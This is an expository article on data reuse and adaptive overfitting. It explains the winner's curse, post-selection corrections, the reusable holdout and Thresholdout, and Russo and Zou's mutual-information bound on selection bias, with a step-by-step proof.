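# Data reuse and adaptive overfitting: the information-theoretic analysis of Russo and Zou

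## Selecting a result and estimating it from the same data

An analyst who uses the same dataset to select a result and estimate its size will, on average, overestimate it. The result stood out partly because chance inflated it in that dataset, and the estimate includes the same inflation. Statisticians call the practice double dipping or data snooping, and the resulting error selection bias or the winner's curse. It affects genetics, clinical trials, online experiments and the choice among predictive models, because people in all these areas search data before reporting results from them. In 2015 Daniel Russo and James Zou showed that the mutual information between the choice and the noise, which measures how strongly one depends on the other, limits the average bias.

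Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 unrelated measurements, none with any real effect, and averages the responses of 100 people for each. Individual responses vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 independent responses divides the spread by √100, so each average has a standard error of 0.1. Most of the averages fall between −0.2 and 0.2, but the largest falls above that range. The chance that all 1,000 lie below some value is the chance that one does, raised to the thousandth power. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, uses this formula to compute that the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average and falls between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases. With a standard error of 0.1, the expected largest average is therefore about 0.32. It rises slowly as candidates are added. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed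 n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give an expected maximum of 3.04 for 500 standard normal draws and 3.85 for 10,000, so twenty times as many candidates raise it by about a quarter.

The usual 95% interval around 0.32 runs from 0.12 to 0.52, which excludes the true value of zero. If the researcher repeats the winning measurement on 100 new people, their average is as likely to fall below zero as above it, because the new data are independent of the selection. The new average will probably be lower because it is a single draw, while 0.32 was the largest of a thousand, not because an effect has faded between the two studies.

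The same thing happens in a milder form when there are real effects. Each estimate is a true value plus noise, so picking the largest estimate favours large noise as well as large true values. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies experiments in which a firm deploys the best-performing treatment, and distinguishes two errors that are easy to confuse. Suppose treatment A has a true value of 0.5 and treatment B 0.4, but B wins with an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is 0.3 above B's true value and 0.2 above the true value of A, the best treatment. The difference of 0.1 between these errors is the regret, the loss from deploying B instead of A. Selection bias, in the sense that matters for Russo and Zou, is the average of the first error, the reported estimate minus the true value of whatever was selected.

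The size of the bias depends on how far the highest true value is above the rest. If one of the thousand measurements had a true value of 1.0, ten standard errors above the others, it would be selected almost every time and its estimate would have almost no bias. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contain the winner's true value. They did so in 88.8% of datasets when the signal was strong, in 77.9% when it was medium, and in under 1% when there was no signal.

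Publishing only significant results is a form of selection, as is taking the maximum. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) used 23,747 trial results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews to estimate that a result just significant at the 5% level overstates the true effect by an expected factor of 1.7. The exaggeration is worst in studies with little power to detect the effect, so a stricter significance threshold, which lowers power further, may increase it, according to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020). Replication projects show the shrinkage directly but cannot isolate its cause. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of 274 published positive claims and found a median correlation of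 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some of that decline was bound to occur because the project included only positive results. Unreported null findings, questionable research practices and differences between the original and repeated studies may account for much of the rest.

### A model that covers informal choices

Russo and Zou (2020), in *How Much Does Your Data Exploration Overfit?*, describe all such searches in the same few terms. A dataset D comes from some probability distribution. An analyst could compute m statistics from it, the candidate estimates φ_1, ..., φ_m. Each has a true value μ_i, its average over fresh datasets from the same distribution. A selection rule T takes the dataset and returns an index between 1 and m, and the analyst reports φ_T. The selection bias is then

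E[φ_T − μ_T],

where the average runs over datasets and over any randomness in the rule itself. In the opening case m is 1,000, every μ_i is zero, T picks the largest average, and the bias is 0.32. An analyst who reports several results fits too: let T be a random draw from those reported, and the formula gives their average bias.

μ_i can differ from the truth in the everyday sense. If a correlation between two variables reflects a common cause, or if a statistic is too high on average even when nobody selects it, μ_i includes that error. Selection bias is only the part of the error that comes from selecting the result.

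Russo and Zou use two recurring characters, Alice and Bob, who have the same data on 1,000 people: their weight at three points in time and the activity ("expression") of 2,000 genes measured from their blood. Alice decides before looking at the data that she will study the change in weight from the first point to the third. She computes its correlation with each gene and reports the highest, so m is 2,000 and T selects the maximum. Her result is still subject to the winner's curse, even though she fixed the question in advance. If no gene were related to weight, and the genes varied independently, her top correlation would still be about 0.11.

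Bob explores the data first. He plots average gene expression at each time point, sees little change between the first and second but a large jump between the second and third, and decides to study the later interval. He notices that half the genes always have low expression and drops them. Then he correlates the expression of each of the remaining 1,000 genes with the weight change over that interval and reports the largest correlation.

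Bob could have reported any of the 2,000 genes paired with any of the three weight changes, so he had 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 candidates, even though he computed only 1,000 correlations and never listed his options. His selection rule T is whatever he would have done with each dataset he might have received, so it is a function of the data even if he couldn't state it. For example, if the jump in expression had come between the first two time points, he would presumably have studied that interval instead.

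In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that an analyst must account for the analyses that different data would have prompted, even though they were never run. They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to do differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which fits a theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits a theory that women respond more to context. The researcher runs one sensible test and does not search through several tests for a significant result. But a significance level describes what would happen across different data sets, and some of those would have led the researcher to a different sensible test, so anyone who relies on the significance level has to take those other tests into account.

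### Why correcting for a fixed list misses Bob

Statisticians have long used corrections for running many tests. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a 5% rate, an average in the opening case has to reach about 0.41 to count as significant, so the typical winner at 0.32 correctly fails. The correction guards against false claims of an effect, but it doesn't change the estimate. Alice's top gene may pass the corrected threshold, but Russo and Zou point out that its correlation will still tend to be smaller in a replication.

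Even the protection against false claims may not hold for Bob, because the standard theory assumes that the analyst fixed the list of tests without looking at the data, and Bob used the data to choose his 1,000 correlations. Suppose a researcher scans the thousand averages of the opening case, keeps the ten largest and applies Bonferroni to those ten. The threshold drops to 0.28, and the largest average exceeds it in about 92% of datasets, although no effect exists. Bob's selection ought to do far less harm, because he dropped genes for low expression, not for low correlation. But a correction based only on the number of tests is the same however those tests were selected.

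One could correct for all 6,000 candidates instead. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) do this for linear regression in *Valid post-selection inference*. They observe that a single analysis often mixes formal search algorithms, inspection of plots and afterthoughts about which variables to keep, so they widen every confidence interval until the guarantee holds for all coefficients in all submodels at once. The intervals are then valid however the analyst chose the model, but 20 predictors can produce more than ten million distinct coefficients to cover. Someone also has to decide which analyses to count. The figure of 6,000 is right for Bob only because Russo and Zou stipulated what he might have done. If he might also have taken logarithms, removed outliers or looked at men and women separately, there are more candidates, and Bob himself may not know how many.

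A different tradition adjusts for the particular selection that took place. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) follow the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists test only quantities whose estimates exceed one standard error in absolute value. A nominal 5% test then rejects about 16% of the true null hypotheses tested, and raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors restores the 5% rate. The calculation is exact, but it requires a mathematical description of the selection rule, which is not available for an unrecorded exploration like Bob's.

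### What fresh data buy and what they cost

Analysts can avoid selection bias by choosing a quantity with one set of data and estimating it with another. If the two sets are independent, the choice is unrelated to the noise in the second, so the selection bias is zero. This holds for any selection rule, even one that nobody can describe. When new data are unavailable, the analyst can split the existing sample at random, explore one part freely and use the other only to estimate the chosen quantity. Fithian and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox, and note that geneticists customarily find promising sites in one cohort and confirm them in another.

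Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise and the selection less reliable. If the 100 people in the opening case are split into two groups of 50, each average has a standard error of 0.14 instead of 0.10. The winner's average is about 0.46 in the first group. In the second group its average is centred on zero, the true effect, but the valid interval around it is 41% wider than one from the full sample. To see the effect on selection, suppose one of the thousand measurements had a true effect of 0.3. It would have the highest average about four times in ten with all 100 people, but only about one time in seven with 50. Swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the answers, called cross-fitting, recovers some of the lost precision. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that cross-fitting did best when treatments were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when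 they differed a lot.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that an analyst who wants untouched data for each of m successive procedures has, on average, only 1/m of the sample for each. Few analysts have enough data for that, so in practice people reuse the held-out data. Some data, such as time series and networks, are hard to split at all because neighbouring observations are not independent. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) warns that an analyst who tries several random splits to check that the result is stable, then reports one of them, has made a new selection.

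### Measuring how much a choice depends on noise

Splitting the data removes all dependence between the choice and the noise. Choosing the largest of a thousand pure-noise averages creates the most dependence possible for a choice among a thousand. Bob's choice falls somewhere in between, and we need a measure of dependence to say where. Information theory provides one, built from a few quantities.

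Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For a selection T that returns i with probability p_i, it is H(T) = −Σ p_i log p_i. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the opening case each of the thousand measurements is equally likely to be selected, so H(T) = log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, the maximum for a choice among a thousand. If one measurement were selected 99% of the time and the others shared the remaining 1% equally, there would still be a thousand candidates, but the entropy would be only about 0.13 nats because there would be much less uncertainty about which one would be selected.

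Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the entropy of X. A fair die roll has an entropy of log 6. Learning whether the roll was even leaves three equally likely faces and an entropy of log 3, so parity provides log 6 − log 3 = log 2 nats of information about the roll. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Russo and Zou call I(T;φ), the mutual information between the selection T and the full set of candidate estimates φ, the information usage. The true values μ_i are constants, so any variation in φ between datasets is noise. A selection made in advance has an information usage of zero. When T is the index of the candidate with the largest average, φ determines T, so the information usage equals the entropy of T, which is 6.9 nats in the opening case.

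KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q assign, and it is zero only if they agree. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats from a fair coin, while the fair coin has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the biased one, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is an average of such divergences. Learning that the die came up even changes its distribution from 1/6 on each of six faces to 1/3 on each of three, a divergence of log 2. Learning that it came up odd gives the same divergence, so the average is the log 2 found above. For selection, the comparison is between the distribution of the estimates before the winner is known and their distribution given that, say, measurement 417 won. The average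 for measurement 417 centres on zero before the winner is known and on 0.32 given that it won.

The data-processing inequality states that processing Y without further access to X cannot increase the information it carries about X. Suppose a friend sees only the parity of the die and reports it wrongly a quarter of the time. The report carries 0.13 nats about the roll, compared with 0.69 for the parity itself, and no processing of the report can recover the difference. Similarly, if Bob makes a decision from a plot and nothing else in the data, that decision can carry no more information about the noise in his candidate correlations than the plot does, however he reaches it.

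The last term concerns the noise itself, since dependence on it matters more when it can take extreme values. A variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

for every number λ. The right-hand side is what a normal variable with standard deviation σ would give, so the condition says that the tails of X are no heavier than that. A fair bet that wins or loses one unit qualifies with σ = 1. So does any bounded variable, with σ equal to half the width of its range. Averaging n independent variables of this kind divides the parameter by √n, and each average in the opening case accordingly has σ = 0.1. Waiting times with an exponential distribution do not qualify, whatever σ one tries. The longest of 1,000 such waits exceeds the mean by about 6.5 standard deviations on average, twice the 3.2 of the normal case, so the same rule applied to the same number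 of candidates produces twice the bias.

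## The origin in adaptive data analysis

The mathematical study of choices like Bob's followed a period of alarm in the empirical sciences. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a researcher makes during a study, such as how much data to collect, which observations to exclude and which measures to compare. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher look for a significant result among a few reasonable analyses. Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. A researcher who could also add ten observations per group, control for gender and drop one of three conditions found something significant in 60.7% of the simulated samples. They then used such freedoms in a real experiment on 20 students and obtained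 statistically significant evidence (p = 0.040) that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues wanted authors to choose a rule for ending data collection before it begins, list every variable and report every condition. Others called for preregistration, in which researchers commit to a whole analysis before seeing the data. In *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues agree that preregistration is safe but object that it can burden researchers and limit their analyses. These remedies also do not show how wrong a result is likely to be when a researcher has used the data to guide the analysis.

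Computer scientists came to that question from machine learning. Vitaly Feldman, writing for IBM Research (2015), recalls learning in a chance conversation with Aaron Roth at a workshop on big data that Roth and several colleagues were working on the same problem as he was. The collaboration that followed also included Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi and Omer Reingold, and the six posted their first paper in November 2014. Hardt and Jonathan Ullman had posted a companion paper on the limits of any solution, *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), that August. Their paper lists the other as forthcoming, under the tentative title "Guilt-free data exploration". Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, credits the two papers together with starting the field.

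### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Dwork and colleagues model an analysis as an exchange between an analyst and an algorithm that holds a dataset D of n records, drawn independently from a population. The analyst sends a function q that gives every possible record a value between 0 and 1, and asks for the average of q over the population. The algorithm returns a number, and the analyst uses that answer and all the earlier ones to choose the next function. The algorithm succeeds if every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true average, whatever strategy the analyst follows.

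If q is 1 for people over six feet tall and 0 for everyone else, its average is the proportion of people over six feet tall. If q is 1 for the records that a classifier labels correctly and 0 for the rest, its average is the classifier's accuracy. Correlations and most standard analyses of independent records also reduce to averages of this kind. Let q(D) be the average of q over the records in D, and let μ_q be its average over the population. These averages correspond to a candidate estimate φ_i and its true value μ_i.

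When the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the algorithm can simply reply with q(D). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded variables, gives for any fixed q

Pr[ |q(D) − μ_q| > τ ] ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n).

With 10,000 records, the chance that a given average is off by more than 0.03 is at most about 3 in 100 million. Even if the analyst asks a million questions, the chance that any of the answers is that far off is at most about 3%.

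The inequality fails once q depends on D, and two questions are enough to produce a large error. In an example of Smith's, the analyst designs the first question so that the trailing digits of its exact average encode every record in the dataset. The second question assigns 1 to the records in the dataset and 0 to everything else. Its sample average is 1, but its true value is close to 0 if the population is large and varied. Smith admits that the example seems contrived, but it shows how exact answers can reveal the sample and let the analyst ask a question that fits only that sample.

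Ordinary analysts can do the same thing by accident. In a blog post that shares the title of the *Science* article, *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) imagines a researcher trying to explain blood pressure from hundreds of variables about diet. The researcher keeps the variables that correlate with blood pressure, fits a regression to them, and runs a textbook significance test on the same data. David Freedman showed in 1983 that this procedure finds significant relationships in pure noise. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the researcher chose the variables in the regression using earlier results from the same data.

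### Why a private answer cannot fit the sample too closely

The six authors' solution was to control what the answers reveal about the sample, and they took their tools from research on privacy. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.05, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.05. An observer who sees the output therefore learns very little about whether any particular person's record was in the data.

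The usual way to achieve this is to add noise. Suppose the algorithm holds 10,000 records and computes an average of values between 0 and 1. Changing one record moves the average by at most 0.0001. The algorithm adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e for every 0.002 away from zero. A shift of 0.0001 then changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^0.05, so ε = 0.05. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.003, compared with up to 0.005 for the sampling error.

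Two properties make the definition useful when we don't know how an analyst chooses her questions. First, anything computed from a private output without looking at the data again is equally private, and this includes the analyst's next question. Second, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the losses from each answer, even when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, if each of 20 answers has ε = 0.0025, the whole exchange has at most ε = 0.05. Earlier researchers had shown that stable learning algorithms, whose results change little when one record changes, do not overfit. But those weaker forms of stability can fail when an analyst runs several stable algorithms in sequence and chooses each one based on the previous result.

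The argument that privacy prevents overfitting takes only a few steps. Suppose a private procedure, the algorithm and the analyst together, reads D and ends with a question q. Pick any record x in D. Replace it with a new record from the same population, and run the procedure again to get a question q′. Since x played no part in the choice of q′, the expected value of q′(x) is just the expected true value of q′. But the two datasets differ in only one record, so privacy ensures that every possible question is nearly as likely in one run as in the other. The expected value of q(x) is therefore at most e^ε times the expected value of q′(x), plus δ. The same holds for each of the n records, and averaging over them gives

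E[q(D)] ≤ e^ε · E[μ_q] + δ.

Because true values are at most 1, the average of q(D) − μ_q is at most e^ε − 1 + δ, or 0.051 when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0. This average is the selection bias defined earlier, with q as the selected statistic. Applying the argument to 1 − q gives the same limit on underestimates.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that some experts already knew this much. Their advance was to show that large errors are rare, and not just that the average error is small. This matters when an analyst asks thousands of questions and needs all the answers to be right. For δ = 0, *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues of their first two papers, shows that q(D) misses μ_q by more than ε with probability at most 6 exp(−ε²n). With 10,000 records and ε = 0.05, that is less than one in ten billion. For most purposes the analyst can proceed as if the data had arrived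 after she chose the question.

The noise makes each answer a little less faithful to the sample, but it limits the gap between sample and population averages on later questions. An algorithm that replies with exact sample averages makes no error relative to the sample, but it has no protection against later questions that fit the sample. An algorithm that always replies 0.5 can't be overfitted, but its answers are useless. Moderate noise is a compromise between these extremes, and the number of questions an algorithm can answer this way depends on how much noise each answer needs.

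### Counting the possible answers

In June 2015 the same group posted *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which adds a simpler guarantee that needs no noise. Suppose that everything the analyst learns from the data is one of M messages, and that the list of possible messages was complete before the data arrived. If she receives message y, she will go on to ask some question q_y. Each q_y is a fixed function, since it depends on the message and not otherwise on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The question she actually asks is one of these M. It can be off by more than τ only if at least one of the M averages is, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

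Pr[ |q(D) − μ_q| > τ ] ≤ 2M exp(−2τ²n).

Adding up probabilities like this is called a union bound. Setting the right-hand side to a permitted failure rate β and solving for τ gives

τ = √( log(2M/β) / (2n) ),

so the error is of order √(log M / n). If the analyst uses random choices of her own, the argument holds for each way those choices could turn out. The logarithm of M, in base 2, is the description length of the message in bits.

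With 10,000 records and a failure rate of 5%, a question fixed in advance has a margin of error of 0.014. If the analyst first receives 20 yes-or-no answers about the data, there are about a million possible sequences of answers, and the margin rises to 0.030. If the 20 answers are instead numbers with ten decimal places, it rises to 0.15. Much of the danger in Smith's two-question example therefore comes from the unnecessary digits.

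The bound also makes it unnecessary to list the analyses Bob might have done. An analyst who has received only 20 bits can be led to at most 2^20 different analyses, however many she could have imagined. The count falls further if most answers are predictable. Suppose she runs up to 1,000 checks that each report only "pass" or "fail", and stops after the fifth failure. There are then about 8 × 10^12 possible sequences of results, so describing one takes 43 bits instead of 1,000.

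A short answer can still violate differential privacy, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a named patient has a disease. Differentially private answers can also be long, such as a number with unlimited digits. Dwork and colleagues covered both kinds of answer with a worst-case measure of information that they called max-information. It lets an analyst combine short answers with private ones (those with δ = 0) and keep a guarantee for the whole combination.

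### A holdout set that analysts can reuse

The same paper applies these ideas to split samples, in which an analyst explores a training set and checks her findings on a holdout set. If she changes her model because of the first check and then checks again, the new model depends on the holdout too. The authors' algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between her and the holdout. When she submits a function q, it does the following:

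1. It computes the average of q on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is above it, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

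The analyst could have computed the training average herself, so when she receives it as the reply, she learns only that the training and holdout sets roughly agree. She learns more about the holdout only when her function has overfitted the training set, and even then the reply is noisy. The required holdout size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number that overfit.

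These rates are good, but they come with large constants. For a tolerance of 0.1, 1,000 questions, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of ten, the theorem requires a holdout of about 17 million records. The authors say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise when testing the algorithm.

Their test used 20,000 artificial records, split evenly between training and holdout. Each record had 10,000 features, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new records. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least one standard error (0.01) in each. From these she took the k features with the strongest training correlations, added them up, giving each the sign of its correlation, and predicted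 the label from the sign of the total. With k = 500, the classifier's accuracy averaged over 63% on both the training set and the holdout across 100 repetitions, but it was no better than chance on fresh data.

The 13 points arise because the analyst used the holdout to choose the features, so it was no longer a fair test of them. A feature of pure noise passes both of the analyst's tests about 5% of the time, so around 500 of the 10,000 survive. Their correlations with the label in the holdout average only 0.015, but their sum leans towards the correct label by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to classify 63% of the holdout records correctly.

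The authors then repeated the analysis with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04. A noise feature's correlations in the two sets typically differ by about 0.014, so Thresholdout would nearly always return the training value, and the selection would use almost no information from the holdout. The holdout could still show that the final classifier was worthless, and Thresholdout's estimates of accuracy were correct to within about 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the features had a weak real relationship with the label, enough for an accuracy of about 61% if the analyst had known which they were. She still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so it had not hidden the real signal.

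This is one strategy on artificial data, and statisticians have specialised methods for analyses that select variables and then fit a model, but Thresholdout has the advantage of needing no description of the strategy. Later researchers have continued to use it and its underlying theory. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) recommends Gaussian noise for long chains of dependent questions, and data splitting or the reusable holdout for short ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) relies on the link between privacy and generalisation, and on the noisy-threshold technique that Thresholdout uses.

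### From safe algorithms to a measure of bias

The *Science* article appeared in August 2015. That November, Russo and Zou (2015) posted a preprint, *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, that took a different approach to the same problem. They presented it in May 2016 at AISTATS, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. By October 2016 they had revised the preprint and renamed it *How Much Does Your Data Exploration Overfit?*, and the final version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in January 2020.

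Dwork and colleagues had asked how an algorithm should answer an analyst's queries so that the analyst cannot overfit, even deliberately. Russo and Zou asked how biased a given analyst's result is on data from a given distribution. Their analyst may look at the data directly. The records need not be independent, so the theory also covers time series and networks.

Bob's case shows why the second question needed its own answer. He looked at an exact plot of average gene expression, which is not differentially private for any useful ε, so the privacy theorem does not apply to what he did next. The description-length bound can count the M decisions he might have made, but M is the same whether his decision depended on noise in the correlations or on something unrelated to them, and whether or not one outcome was nearly certain from the start. Mutual information reflects both differences, and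 is low when one gene's signal is so strong that Bob would select it in almost any dataset. Russo and Zou make the same point about stability and privacy, which do not account for signal strength because they have to hold for every distribution.

This precision has drawbacks. A privacy guarantee follows from the algorithm's design, so the person who runs it can know ε in advance. Information usage depends on the analyst's habits and the unknown distribution of the data, so it has to be calculated or limited for each case. It also controls only the average bias. Dwork and colleagues point out in a later version of their first paper that it does not give the high-probability guarantees that their approach does, so an analyst with low information usage can still, on rare occasions, report a result that is badly wrong. They say the same of two other measures of stability that Raef Bassily and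 colleagues analysed in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), posted in the same month as Russo and Zou's preprint.

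## The mutual-information bound on selection bias

Russo and Zou's main theorem covers any selection rule, including one like Bob's that nobody wrote down. Suppose the noise in every candidate, φ_i − μ_i, is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. Then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 I(T;φ)).

The left-hand side is the size of the selection bias, whether the reports are too high or too low on average. If the analyst chooses in advance, the information usage I(T;φ) is zero, so the bias is zero. The bound holds even if the candidates are correlated and the analyst makes some decisions at random. The number of candidates, m, does not appear in the formula, but it still limits the information usage, which cannot exceed log m.

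Often each candidate is an average of n independent observations. If σ now stands for the parameter of a single observation, the average has parameter σ/√n, and the bound becomes

σ √(2 I(T;φ) / n).

To halve the bound, an analyst needs four times as many observations, or a selection rule that uses a quarter as much information.

### The bound for a thousand null averages

In the opening case the standard error is 0.1 and the information usage is log 1,000, or 6.91 nats, so the bound is 0.1 × √(2 × 6.91) = 0.372. The true bias is 0.324, so the bound exceeds it by about 15%.

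Suppose the researcher ranks the averages and reports one drawn at random from the top 100. Each of the thousand measurements is still equally likely to be reported, so the entropy of the choice remains log 1,000. But someone who knew all the averages could only narrow the choice to 100 equally likely candidates, which leaves an uncertainty of log 100. The information usage is the difference, log 1,000 − log 100 = log 10, or 2.30 nats. The bound falls to 0.215 and the true bias to about 0.175. These figures also apply to the average bias if the researcher reports all of the top 100.

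### Why the bound holds

The proof calculates how far selection shifts the average of the selected estimate and how much information a shift of that size requires. Let p_i be the probability that T picks candidate i, and let Δ_i be the average of φ_i − μ_i over the datasets where T picks i. The selection bias is the weighted average Σ p_i Δ_i. In the opening case, every p_i is 1/1,000 and every Δ_i is 0.324.

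**Write the information as an average of divergences.** With D(P‖Q) for the KL divergence of P from Q,

I(T;φ) = Σ p_i · D(φ given T = i ‖ φ).

In the opening case, learning that measurement 417 has the highest average rules out every arrangement of the averages in which it doesn't. The remaining arrangements had a total probability of 1 in 1,000, so each becomes 1,000 times as likely. Each divergence is therefore log 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

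**Keep only the selected estimate.** If T picks candidate i, the bias depends on φ_i alone. By the data-processing inequality, ignoring the other estimates cannot increase the divergence. So if we write D_i for D(φ_i given T = i ‖ φ_i),

I(T;φ) ≥ Σ p_i D_i.

In the opening case, D_i compares the distribution of the largest of 1,000 averages with that of an ordinary one. It is 5.91 nats, so the upper bound used in this step is almost exactly one nat too large.

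**Relate divergence to averages.** A formula named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan connects the divergence between two distributions to the averages of a quantity X under each of them:

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[X] − log E_Q[e^X].

It holds for any X for which the averages exist, and some choice of X makes the two sides equal or brings them as close as we like. The inequality has a short proof. Reweighting an average under Q so that it becomes an average under P gives

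E_Q[e^X] ≥ E_P[e^X · Q/P] = E_P[exp(X − log(P/Q))] ≥ exp(E_P[X] − D(P‖Q)).

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the formula. The formula implies that if P is close to Q, a quantity whose exponential has a modest average under Q cannot have a large average under P.

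**Apply the formula to the noise.** Let P be the distribution of φ_i when T picks i, let Q be its distribution before the choice is known, and let X be λ(φ_i − μ_i) for some number λ. The average of X under P is λΔ_i. The sub-Gaussian condition limits the other term to λ²σ²/2, since that is exactly how the condition was defined. Therefore

D_i ≥ λΔ_i − λ²σ²/2.

**Choose the best λ.** The inequality holds for every λ, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side largest. As a function of λ it is a parabola with its peak at λ = Δ_i/σ², and substituting that value gives

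D_i ≥ Δ_i² / (2σ²).

Shifting the mean of the noise by Δ_i therefore takes at least Δ_i²/(2σ²) nats. The same bound holds for a downward shift, where λ is negative, so the theorem also limits underestimates. In the opening case, a shift of 0.324 takes at least 5.25 nats.

**Average over the choices.** Combining the last result with the second step gives 2σ² I(T;φ) ≥ Σ p_i Δ_i². The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which is Jensen's inequality again, so

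(Σ p_i Δ_i)² ≤ Σ p_i Δ_i² ≤ 2σ² I(T;φ).

The left-hand side is the square of the selection bias, and taking square roots proves the theorem.

The 15% gap in the opening case builds up in two steps. The full 6.91 nats correspond to a bias of 0.372, the 5.91 nats left after ignoring the other estimates correspond to 0.344, and 5.25 nats correspond to the true bias of 0.324. The final averaging adds nothing to the gap because all the shifts are equal.

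Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, give a slightly shorter proof that uses the same λ for every candidate. Averaging the inequality for D_i over the choices then gives, for any positive λ,

E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ I(T;φ)/λ + λσ²/2,

and the best λ is √(2 I(T;φ))/σ. They point out that the textbook argument for the largest of m noisy variables ends with the same expression, but with log m in place of I(T;φ). The theorem thus treats a rule that uses I nats like a choice of the largest among e^I candidates. A random draw from the top 100 of 1,000 gets the same bound as picking the largest of ten. Jiao and colleagues also extend the argument to noise with heavier tails, for which the square-root formula no longer holds.

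### The bound as a comparison with fresh data

The theorem is a special case of a lemma about any two dependent variables, which Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove with the same Donsker–Varadhan argument. Let f be a function of X and Y, and let X̄ and Ȳ be independent variables with the same individual distributions as X and Y. If f(X̄, Ȳ) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

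|E[f(X, Y)] − E[f(X̄, Ȳ)]| ≤ σ √(2 I(X;Y)).

The theorem follows from the lemma when X is the candidate estimates, Y is the choice T, and f is the error φ_T − μ_T. In the independent version, the analyst chooses a measurement with one dataset and estimates it with another, so her average error is zero. The lemma limits how far her average error can be from zero when she uses one dataset for both.

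Here f is the error, the estimate minus its true value μ_i, because using the estimate could make σ far too large. If the true values range from 0 to 10, for example, an estimate chosen independently of its noise would vary widely from one report to the next because the reports cover different quantities. Subtracting μ_i keeps that variation from counting as noise. The lemma also does not need a finite list of candidates, which makes it useful for predictors with continuous parameters. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) starts from the same lemma.

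### When some estimates are noisier than others

Candidates often have different standard errors, because one measurement has more missing data than another or because one subgroup is smaller. If φ_i − μ_i has parameter σ_i, Russo and Zou show that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ √(E[σ_T²]) · √(2 I(T;φ)).

The proof is the same up to the choice of λ, which now gives |Δ_i| ≤ σ_i √(2D_i). Averaging over the choices and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the noise from the information:

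Σ p_i σ_i √(2D_i) ≤ √(Σ p_i σ_i²) · √(2 Σ p_i D_i).

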